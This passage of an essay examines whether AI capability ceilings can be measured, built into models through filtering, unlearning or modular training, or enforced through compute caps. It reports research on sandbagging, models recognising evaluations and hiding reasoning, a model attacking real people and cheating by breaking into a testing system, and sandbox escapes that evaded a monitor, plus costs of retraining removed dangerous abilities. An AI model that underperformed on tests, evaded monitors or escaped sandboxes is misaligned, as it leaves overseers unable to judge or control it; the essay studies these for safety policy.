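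Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, accepts that people slow things down but denies that automating their tasks will remove them from the process. In a September 2026 comment on the figures behind Claude's 26%, he noted that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale was still at 0%. He expected little sudden change even if it reached 100%. Once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI. That leaves the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down, such as deciding what is worth doing and noticing that two results do not fit together.

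Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. He considers this human bottleneck a good thing. People don't need to approve every step, as long as they can understand what is happening and intervene at enough points in the process.

The precedent is stronger evidence about the present than about the future. Work between tasks is hard to automate partly because nobody has recorded it, and agents that take part in whole projects will produce such records. Amdahl's law also implies that the last human step becomes the most valuable one to remove. Narayanan thinks that recursive self-improvement could break the balance if no people remained in the loop, and that regulators should target such closed loops instead of setting thresholds for computing power. He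 predicts that the human bottleneck will persist in ordinary work, but he would rely on law to preserve it where losing it matters most.

Narayanan also disputes the idea that AI has a natural direction. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) attribute the emphasis on automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science, and argue that researchers could put more effort into tools that make teams of people and models more capable. This also counters the missile illustration. An engineer who can't improve the missile's shape any further must let it steer, but designers of thinking tools may still have many untried improvements. Loom and the font tool suggest that some exist, though neither has shown gains comparable to those of coding agents.

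Keeping a person in the process does not ensure that they control it. Fortune reported that Narayanan uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which the nominal overseer takes the blame for an automated system but lacks the information or authority to direct it. Gwern saw the same risk in American drone warfare, where operational pressure seemed to be turning human overseers into rubber stamps. Narayanan thinks designers can avoid this outcome. They would have to give the overseer enough time to understand a decision and the power to refuse it, both of which slow the system down.

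## Whether a ceiling can be defined and measured

If tools tend to turn into agents, a ceiling on capability is useful only when someone can tell that a system has exceeded it. Some proposals limit computation instead, because it is easier to count. A capability ceiling requires a test, and the result of an AI test depends heavily on how the tester runs it.

### One model on both sides of the line

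In an invented example, a rule bars any model from solving more than 50% of a set of 100 software security problems. The developer gives its model a plain prompt and one attempt at each problem, and it solves 38%. An outside laboratory puts the same model in a better scaffold, which lets it run its own code and read the error messages, and it solves 52%. With ten attempts at each problem, it solves 61% at least once. The weights are the same in all three tests, but the model is under the ceiling in the first and over it in the other two.

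The rule therefore has to specify which ability it limits, since a model may be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. It also has to specify the tasks, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Allowing ten attempts makes sense when testing for break-ins, because an attacker learns at once which attempt worked and can ignore the failures. It makes less sense for laboratory work, where each attempt may take weeks.

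The rule also needs a margin for chance. If the 100 problems are a random sample of the problems that matter, a score of 38% is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 48%. The score of 52% is compatible with about 42% to 62%, so it doesn't prove that the model is over the ceiling. Developers' published thresholds mostly describe an ability in words and leave these choices to their own testers.

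### How much the scaffold matters

Real models show the same pattern. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. On another coding test, a single model's scores differed by up to nearly 48 percentage points between scaffolds.

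Some of these differences come from flaws in the testing. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test software and 73.4% with a full one. It also points out that researchers had not checked whether changing the scaffold moves a score more than running the same test again does. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted one model's result by four out of 15 customer-service tasks, but chance alone could account for about two.

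There is also evidence that scaffolds sometimes matter little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold mainly changed how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the models used. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Token use still matters for a ceiling, because someone with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts when each uses half as many tokens. For this reason, *CT0* (2026) argues that a score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, measures the budget as much as the model unless the tester states the budget.

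In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's score on Cybench. A tester can therefore raise the budget until the score stops rising, and treat that score as the model's best in that scaffold. The model may score higher in a different scaffold, so *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing each model in several.

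Fine-tuning is a harder case because it can either make a model more reliable at something it could already do or teach it something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws this distinction. A ceiling is meant to cover the first kind of gain, but almost any model could learn a forbidden skill with enough further training. A workable rule might count an ability as present if someone could bring it out for less than a stated cost.

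### What an average leaves out

Even a carefully run test can produce a misleading score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. But when they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers, they succeeded on only 85.8% of the groups on average.

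Models with similar average scores can differ much more in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so their results exaggerate how often models fail easy questions in general. People answered 90.8% of the questions correctly in their original form.

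The right measure for a ceiling depends on the danger. If one success is enough to cause harm, the tester should check whether the model succeeds at least once in many attempts. If the harm requires a long series of correct steps, reliability matters more. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5, its score on the stricter measure rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, but its chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of attempts stayed close to 100%. A ceiling based only on whether the model could ever do the task would not have reflected this improvement.

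### The tool and the person using it

A capability ceiling applies to the tool, but society may care more about what a person can do with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology problems to 57 novices, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so testing only the models would have overstated what these novices could do. A more skilful user could get more out of the same models, which testing only the novices would have missed.

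People can also supply abilities that a tool lacks, as chess players once did for their programs, so a person and a tool together can exceed a ceiling that the tool alone stays under. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

A general ceiling on how much an augmentation tool can help its users would defeat the tool's purpose. A ceiling makes sense only for particular subjects, such as dangerous areas of biological research. Even for those, a single number is hard to set, because the same assistant may help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all.

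### An uplift trial

Researchers measure uplift much as they would test a drug. They recruit the kind of people they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same tasks, equipment and time, but only one gets the AI. The researchers decide in advance which result will count, and the people who grade the work don't know who had help. The difference between the groups can be negative, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term.

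In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part in a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that modelled how a biologist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. Everybody could use the internet, and 77 people, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

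Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but chance could easily produce that difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that too. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This trial therefore could not show whether the models would meet a limit that allowed AI to raise success by no more than half.

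It is also unclear why the AI helped so little. Many people thought the novices lacked hands-on skill, which text cannot easily teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used them with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

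*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such trials should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, and that a single yes-or-no test makes little sense. Description is more useful for understanding a risk, but anyone enforcing a ceiling eventually has to decide whether a tool exceeds it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how a ceiling can be defined and measured. In the study, 527 non-experts planned imaginary attacks in four weapons fields, with or without help from an unreleased model. The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale. Uplift met both criteria in one field. Nobody carried out the plans, so the result depends on experts'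 estimates of whether they would have worked.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to draw out its abilities. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call "sandbagging". A ceiling could encourage this, because if being released would further any of a model's goals, the model has a reason to score below the limit. To sandbag successfully, it would have to recognise the test, know which score to avoid, and keep its plan out of the written reasoning that testers read.

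*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, gives evidence about models recognising evaluations and concealing their reasoning. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

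These results do not show that any model underperformed on purpose, since a model can reason about whether it is being tested and still perform as well as it can. But they make a low score weaker evidence of inability, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to detect deliberate underperformance. Testers can also fine-tune the model on a few examples of the task. If its score then rises much more than so few examples could explain, the model probably already had the ability.

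A model that suspects it is being tested is not always more cautious. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour even when a model says it believes the situation is a simulation.

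Scores can also be too high. AISI found that models tried to cheat on capability tests. One hacking test was impossible because of a setup mistake, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. An evaluator who counts an answer obtained by cheating as a solution will credit the model with the wrong skill, although the cheating may reveal another skill that the ceiling should cover.

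### "This system cannot do X"

A developer that wants to show that its assistant is under a ceiling has to argue that the assistant is unable to do what lies above it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the biologist's assistant, the claim might be that it cannot design a more dangerous virus. Nobody should test that directly, so the evidence comes from safer tasks that require some of the same skills. The argument is that a system that fails the safer tasks, even when testers do their best to help it succeed, would also fail at the dangerous one. This argument fails if the dangerous task can be done without those skills.

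An assistant may be unable to design a virus because of the model itself or because of its surroundings. The model may never have learned enough biology, or it may know enough but be unable to act on the knowledge because a filter blocks its answers or it has no connection to laboratory equipment. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish claims about capability from claims about constraints. An assistant meets a capability ceiling only if the model itself lacks the ability.

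Showing that a model lacks an ability takes a great deal of evidence. Skilled testers have to try several scaffolds, large budgets and fine-tuning, with the safeguards off. Even then, repeated failures don't prove that the ability is absent, because the testers may simply have failed to bring it out.

When a model's surroundings limit what it can do, engineers can inspect every connection and may be able to prove that a simple one blocks a forbidden action. They also need people and models to try to get past the barriers. When AISI told models to escape from its weakest simulated sandbox (a closed test environment), Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of cases. When it tried, it escaped without alerting the monitor 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all cases. The monitor read only the model's actions, and it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This evidence applies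 only to the setup the testers examined, so a user who runs the same model elsewhere needs a new argument that the limit holds.

A test after repairs may not show whether a model lacks an ability or is only kept from using it. When Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, the developer added training examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. In a second round of testing, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is good evidence that the repaired product gives less help with dangerous tasks, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the filter is outside the model and the training may have taught the model only to withhold information.

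Arguments from inability also get weaker with time. In the invented example, suppose the developer releases its model based on the 38% score, and somebody publishes the better scaffold six months later. The claim that the model cannot pass 50% is then false, even though the weights haven't changed. Lee and colleagues contrast this with traditional engineering, where a safety argument mostly stays valid until someone changes the design. If a company builds its product on another firm's model, the supplier may also update the model without telling it.

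### Margins and repeated tests

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that engineers build safe bridges without knowing the exact strength of every beam. They make the bridge stronger than they expect it to need to be and inspect it regularly. An AI developer could likewise keep its model well below the ceiling and retest it whenever a better scaffold appears. The measurement would not have to be exact, because a model that solves 90% of the problems with a plain prompt is over a 50% ceiling by any reasonable method. Evidence that some scaffolds mainly change costs, and that larger budgets can stop helping, suggests that the measurement error is often small enough for a safety margin to cover.

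The margin is difficult to choose. In the invented example, better elicitation added 23 points to the plain score. If the developer expects the same gain next time, it should keep the plain score below 27%. Claude Opus 4.5's two scores differed by only 9.5 points, which would allow a plain score of about 40%. To allow for the largest reported difference, nearly 48 points, the developer would have to keep the score at about 2%, and few people would want the resulting tool. A margin is therefore practical only when testers know from experience how much elicitation usually adds for the ability being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework just 25% for how well it accounted for such later improvements.

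Tests can be repeated quickly and at low cost when a computer grades them, but uplift trials take much longer. Nearly eight months passed between the start of the trial by Hong and colleagues and its publication. *TasteVal* measured a doubling about every three months in skill at choosing experiments. At that rate, a skill would grow roughly sixfold during such a trial and its publication. Developers could run automatic tests often and use occasional trials to check what the scores mean for real users, but the link between test scores and trial results may change as models and users improve.

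Margins do not solve sandbagging, because past gains from better scaffolds do not show how much a model might deliberately underperform. Retesting helps only if the developer can act on the result, which it cannot do after releasing an open-weight model. The margin for such a model must therefore cover, at release, every improvement that anyone will make for as long as people use it.

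## Whether a ceiling can be built into the model

If a model lacked the forbidden ability, better prompts and scaffolds could not bring it out, so the developer would need a smaller safety margin. Researchers have tried to build such models by intervening before, during and after training. They usually check the result by training the model further on the missing subject and measuring how much training it takes to restore the ability, since a quick return suggests that the model had it all along.

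### Leaving material out of the training data

The most direct method is to keep a subject out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged documents by searching for words typical of the subject, and about 92% of the collection passed without further checks. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. The milder version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

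To test the models safely, O'Brien and colleagues asked them about biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with what an attacker would need to know. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added to finished models had withstood.

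The filter did not help when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well if the prompt included the right summary. The models had lost the facts but could still read a passage and use it. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text, and it stopped the models from using the supplied facts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied facts. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the reader is a novice who needs the model to explain the passage.

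Resistance to 10,000 steps is also weaker protection than it sounds. The 305 million tokens amount to about 1/1,800 of the original training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. Getting the text may be harder, since the harmless datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make.

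In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this hurt performance on medical text as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents hurt it as much as a cut by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse in biology, but its scores in other subjects held up. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the leading models are far larger. However, Rathi and Radford warned that the trend might reverse in very large models, which may be able to learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

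Maiwald and colleagues trained biological models, which work with protein sequences instead of language, on data that excluded viral proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The exclusion made them worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. But the computation required rose steeply with model size, from under 0.04 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> operations) for models with 35 million parameters or fewer to between 14 and 24 exaFLOP for the largest.

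The largest filtered model regained part of the ability even from permitted data. After further training only on measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins on one set of tests, and 33% on another.

Developers have to decide how much of a field to leave out. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes excluding only the tiny share of biology that carries the highest risk, which would leave the biologist's assistant nearly intact. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that filtering a whole field of science lasts better than filtering a niche topic, probably because a model can easily fill a small gap using the related material it has learned. Broader filtering may therefore last longer but make the assistant less useful to the biologist.

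### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, whereas unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should keep and what it should forget, then adjusts the weights to minimise a quantity such as

(error on what it should keep) − (error on what it should forget)

The model then gets worse at the forbidden subject while staying good at the rest.

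In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases information. They retrained models on some of the unlearned facts, then asked about the others. The retraining data did not contain the answers, so any recovery had to come from information still in the weights. Accuracy returned close to its original level for facts from pre-training, which suggests that unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than erased it. Accuracy recovered even after unlearning so drastic that the models' accuracy on subjects they should have kept fell to 25%.

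*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that further training on web text unrelated to biology restored unlearned biology knowledge, in most cases within 100 steps. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could therefore undo the limit by accident. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not have this weakness, because ordinary encyclopedia text contained too little of the missing knowledge to restore it.

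Newer methods resist retraining better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly after standard unlearning, about the same as guessing. After retraining on 60 examples, it answered 63% correctly. With the new method, it answered only 36% correctly after the same retraining. But 60 examples is a very mild test compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used.

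Unlearning can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmful and harmless requests about the same subject share much of their processing in a model's early and middle layers, so a change aimed at one can disturb the other. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods that change a model's parameters weakened its general reasoning, which they did not target.

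### Confining an ability to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control where in its network a model stores knowledge of a subject. During training, a program calculates a correction to each weight, called a gradient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version of the method to remove knowledge of biology. When the training text was about biology, the researchers blocked the corrections to most of the network, so only a reserved group of weights learned from it. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off, which taught the rest of the network to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

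An experiment tested this method on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering the training data. The method made learning about other subjects roughly 6% less efficient.

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. With gradient routing, unlabelled biology text still tends to change the reserved weights more than the others, so deleting those weights removes much of what the model learned from that text.

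*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be kept or removed, so a single training run produces 16 possible versions, and a company could give approved users abilities that are missing from everyone else's version. When only half of the training data was labelled, a model with a module removed handled that module's field about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

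Removal became more complete as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens when they tried to restore the abilities. They expect an attacker with much more data or computation to recover some of the missing abilities, even in a filtered model.

### Training a fresh model on selected outputs

One way to make unlearning last is distillation, in which a new model (the "student") learns from the outputs of an existing one (the "teacher"). If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its outputs contain little about it for the student to learn.

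Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why it helps to start with a fresh network. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new network with random weights to imitate the English-only model until each behaved almost identically to it. When they taught Korean to both imitators, the fresh one learned about as slowly as the English-only model, but the formerly bilingual one learned much faster because its weights had kept traces of Korean that its outputs did not reveal.

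Fresh students also relearned more slowly when their teacher was a model that had unlearned Korean by standard methods. Because training a student from scratch is expensive, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model instead and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α destroys more of what remains in the weights but requires a longer repair, and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, this method made the loss of capability as durable as filtering and retraining would, using 60–80% of the computation. With a 2-billion-parameter model and questions related to weapons, it also slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model on too little data.

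A model can relearn quickly even if it contains none of the forbidden information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model has no information from the excluded data but acquires the ability in one training step. The speed of relearning also depends on how training arranged the rest of the network, so checking what data a model was trained on cannot replace a retraining test.

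### Facts about one field, skills for every field

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a particular field. Virology has its own vocabulary and papers, so a developer can find the text and take it out. Reasoning, planning and programming are the skills that make an assistant useful for thinking, but they don't come from a separate set of texts that a developer could remove. The biologist can look up a fact, but wants help comparing explanations, designing the next experiment and analysing the data. An attacker who supplied the missing facts could use the same skills, as *Deep Ignorance* showed with questions that included paper summaries.

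O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Filtering has been much less successful against broad tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require precise knowledge. General reasoning is probably also hard to filter out, since a model can learn some of it from almost any careful explanation.

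Training a model in one kind of reasoning can improve its performance in another. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a model to reason about code raised its mathematics scores by an average of 5.3 percentage points without any additional mathematics training. But *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on mathematics did not generalise to programming, or vice versa.

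Zhao, Fang and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). They trained models on a collection of 10 trillion tokens, separated by kind of text. Pure program code made the models better at programming but tended to hold back complex mathematics. The wider gains that people often attribute to code came from text that combined code or mathematics with ordinary language. If so, a developer who wanted to cap reasoning would have to remove not only program code but also textbooks, tutorials and worked answers from every field, and the resulting assistant would be of little use to the biologist.

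### Leaving out training for long-range planning

A developer who worries mainly about autonomous agents could leave out a stage of training instead of a subject. Models become good at long projects partly through reinforcement learning that rewards the outcome of many steps. The developer could reward only single answers and short pieces of work. The model might then have broad knowledge and reason well within one answer, but do poorly on a project that lasts for days. This would preserve some of the gaps in ability that *Cyborgism* proposed people should fill.

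Nobody appears to have published an experiment that leaves out this training and measures how much planning ability is missing, or how quickly further training restores it. The closest evidence is discouraging because it suggests that a model could learn to plan from tasks the developer considers harmless. In *PILOT* (2026), a method that taught models to plan their solutions to mathematics problems also helped with programming, and training on code helped with mathematics. Each plan covered a single problem, so the result may not apply to planning a week's work.

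Anyone with the weights could also add the missing training later. Even without that training, a software scaffold can keep the long-term plan outside the model and give the model one short task at a time. A gap in planning is probably easier to work around than a gap in knowledge, because general-purpose software can supply the plan, while an attacker has to find the missing facts.

### Whether anyone has capped a general ability

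Researchers have removed some narrow skills from models. Lee, Foote and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a small model while preserving addition and subtraction, and distillation made the loss more durable. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reduced a model's score on a programming test to zero while preserving its ability to solve mathematics problems. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), the stronger of two methods cut performance in a chosen skill, such as mathematics or Python programming, by over 80%, usually with less than 10% loss elsewhere. But that method detects requests that call for the skill and abstains from answering them, so the skill is still in the model.

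It can be hard to tell what such methods have removed. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), an early study that deleted parts of a network to remove coding ability, did not establish whether the model had lost the principles of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code. Some abilities are also harder to remove than others. When *SCALPEL* (2026) tried to remove 24 abilities one at a time from a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points for translation but only 4.5 for analogical reasoning.

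These experiments tried to eliminate a skill, whereas a ceiling on reasoning would have to let the model reason up to a chosen level and no further. Roland and colleagues came close to this within a single field. They turned up the strength of a module from zero to one, which gradually restored the model's ability in that field to its normal level without affecting the rest of the model. But each module covers one field, and a user who has the module's weights can turn it up all the way.

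Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, tested graded limits on general school ability, though only through instructions. They told three open-weight models to answer 1,568 exam questions as people at different stages of education, from a kindergartener to a university teacher. The models still correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions above their assigned level. When the models were explicitly allowed to say they did not know, this fell to 37% for one model and 43% for another, but only to 80% for the third. A stronger intervention, which also wrote the beginning of the response, reduced the third model's figure to 25%, but its accuracy on questions within its assigned level also fell, from 88% to 51%.

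None of these experiments has capped a general ability such as reasoning at a chosen level and made the cap last through further training, and apparently no other published experiment has either. Making a model smaller would weaken its reasoning, but it would weaken its other abilities too.

### Open weights and the cost of restoring an ability

Open-weight release is the hardest test for a built-in limit because the model has no other safeguards, and an attacker can work on it in private for as long as it takes. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so abilities that companies now reserve for approved users may soon be available in models that anyone can alter.

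A limit that specialists can undo may still stop many other people. To restore a missing ability, someone has to find the right text, prepare it and train a model on it, and many people who could type a dangerous question cannot do all three. According to O'Brien and colleagues, computing for a single attempt can cost less than $100, but assembling good training material on a truly dangerous subject may take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help.

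Partial removal can also support other safeguards in a closed model. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to do more of its reasoning in writing, where a monitor could notice it. This advantage will shrink if models keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down.

The weakness of this case is that only one person or group has to pay to restore an ability. Suppose a group spends $200,000 doing so and posts the altered model online. If a thousand people use it, that is $200 per user, and the users themselves may pay nothing. Partial removal is therefore most useful against people who act alone, and for abilities that few skilled groups would want to share.

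Filtering would also work better if the missing data were hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues suggest combining it with controls on access to dangerous data or to the models themselves. Their protein models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to predict its sequences well, and did not readily learn this from other families. An attacker without those examples would have much less to retrain on, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

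## Whether limits on computing power can serve as the ceiling

Some people who want a ceiling would put it on computing power because chips have to be manufactured, whereas anyone can copy a training set or a stolen model for almost nothing. An inspector could count operations without testing the model, avoiding disputes about scaffolds and concerns about sandbagging.

### Why computation can stand in for capability

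More computing power allows a larger network and more training data, and models with more of both have generally performed better. Before a training run starts, a company has to estimate how many operations it will need, so a government could refuse permission in advance. Capability tests are possible only once the model exists, and by then someone can steal it.

In *How to not build AGI*, the enforcement chapter of his essay, Aguirre compared large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Only a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, build hardware around them. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks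 the industry.

Computation is still an indirect measure. Aguirre called it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 but took less computation to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that market pressure kept OpenAI from taking the time for a larger training run.

### Two reporting levels and two caps

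Aguirre proposed one pair of limits on the total computation behind an AI system and another on how fast it runs. The table converts the speed limits into numbers of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time, at Aguirre's rate of about 1,000 chips for 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

| | Total computation | Speed in use | Chips running at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report above | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second | About 1,000 H100s |
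| Prohibited above | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | About 100,000 H100s |

A system running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in 10<sup>27</sup> / 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days. Real clusters take longer because chips spend some time waiting for data. As of March 2025, no company had yet reached the total cap. Aguirre meant both caps as starting values that governments could adjust.

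Under the accounting rules in Aguirre's appendix, the total includes preparing the data, fine-tuning the model and producing the answer, as well as the final training run. If some of the data came from another AI system, the computation behind that system also counts, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. Long chains of AI work with nobody involved would therefore use up the allowance, while a significant change by a person would restart the count. Someone would have to decide how large a change counts as significant.

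Discarded experiments do not count toward the cap. If a company trains 20 models and keeps one, only that one has to fit under it. This is a reasonable way to measure the finished system, but it lets companies use as much computing power as they like to search for better training methods, which weaken the cap.

### How quickly a cap loses its grip

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a cap that is meant to hold capability still has to fall at the same rate:

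cap after *t* years = 10<sup>27</sup> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

Aguirre cited a study of image recognition in which *r* was 2.5. At that rate, the cap after three years would have to be 10<sup>27</sup> / 15.6, or 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He acknowledged that if the most capable systems improved this quickly, a limit on computation would not stay useful for long.

Recent estimates for language models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the available studies and estimates about 10 when all stages of training are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of performance with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025. This is the right quantity for a ceiling, because a ceiling fails as soon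 as anyone can reach the forbidden level with little computing power. The median was 16, and a weighted average gave the 60 in the title.

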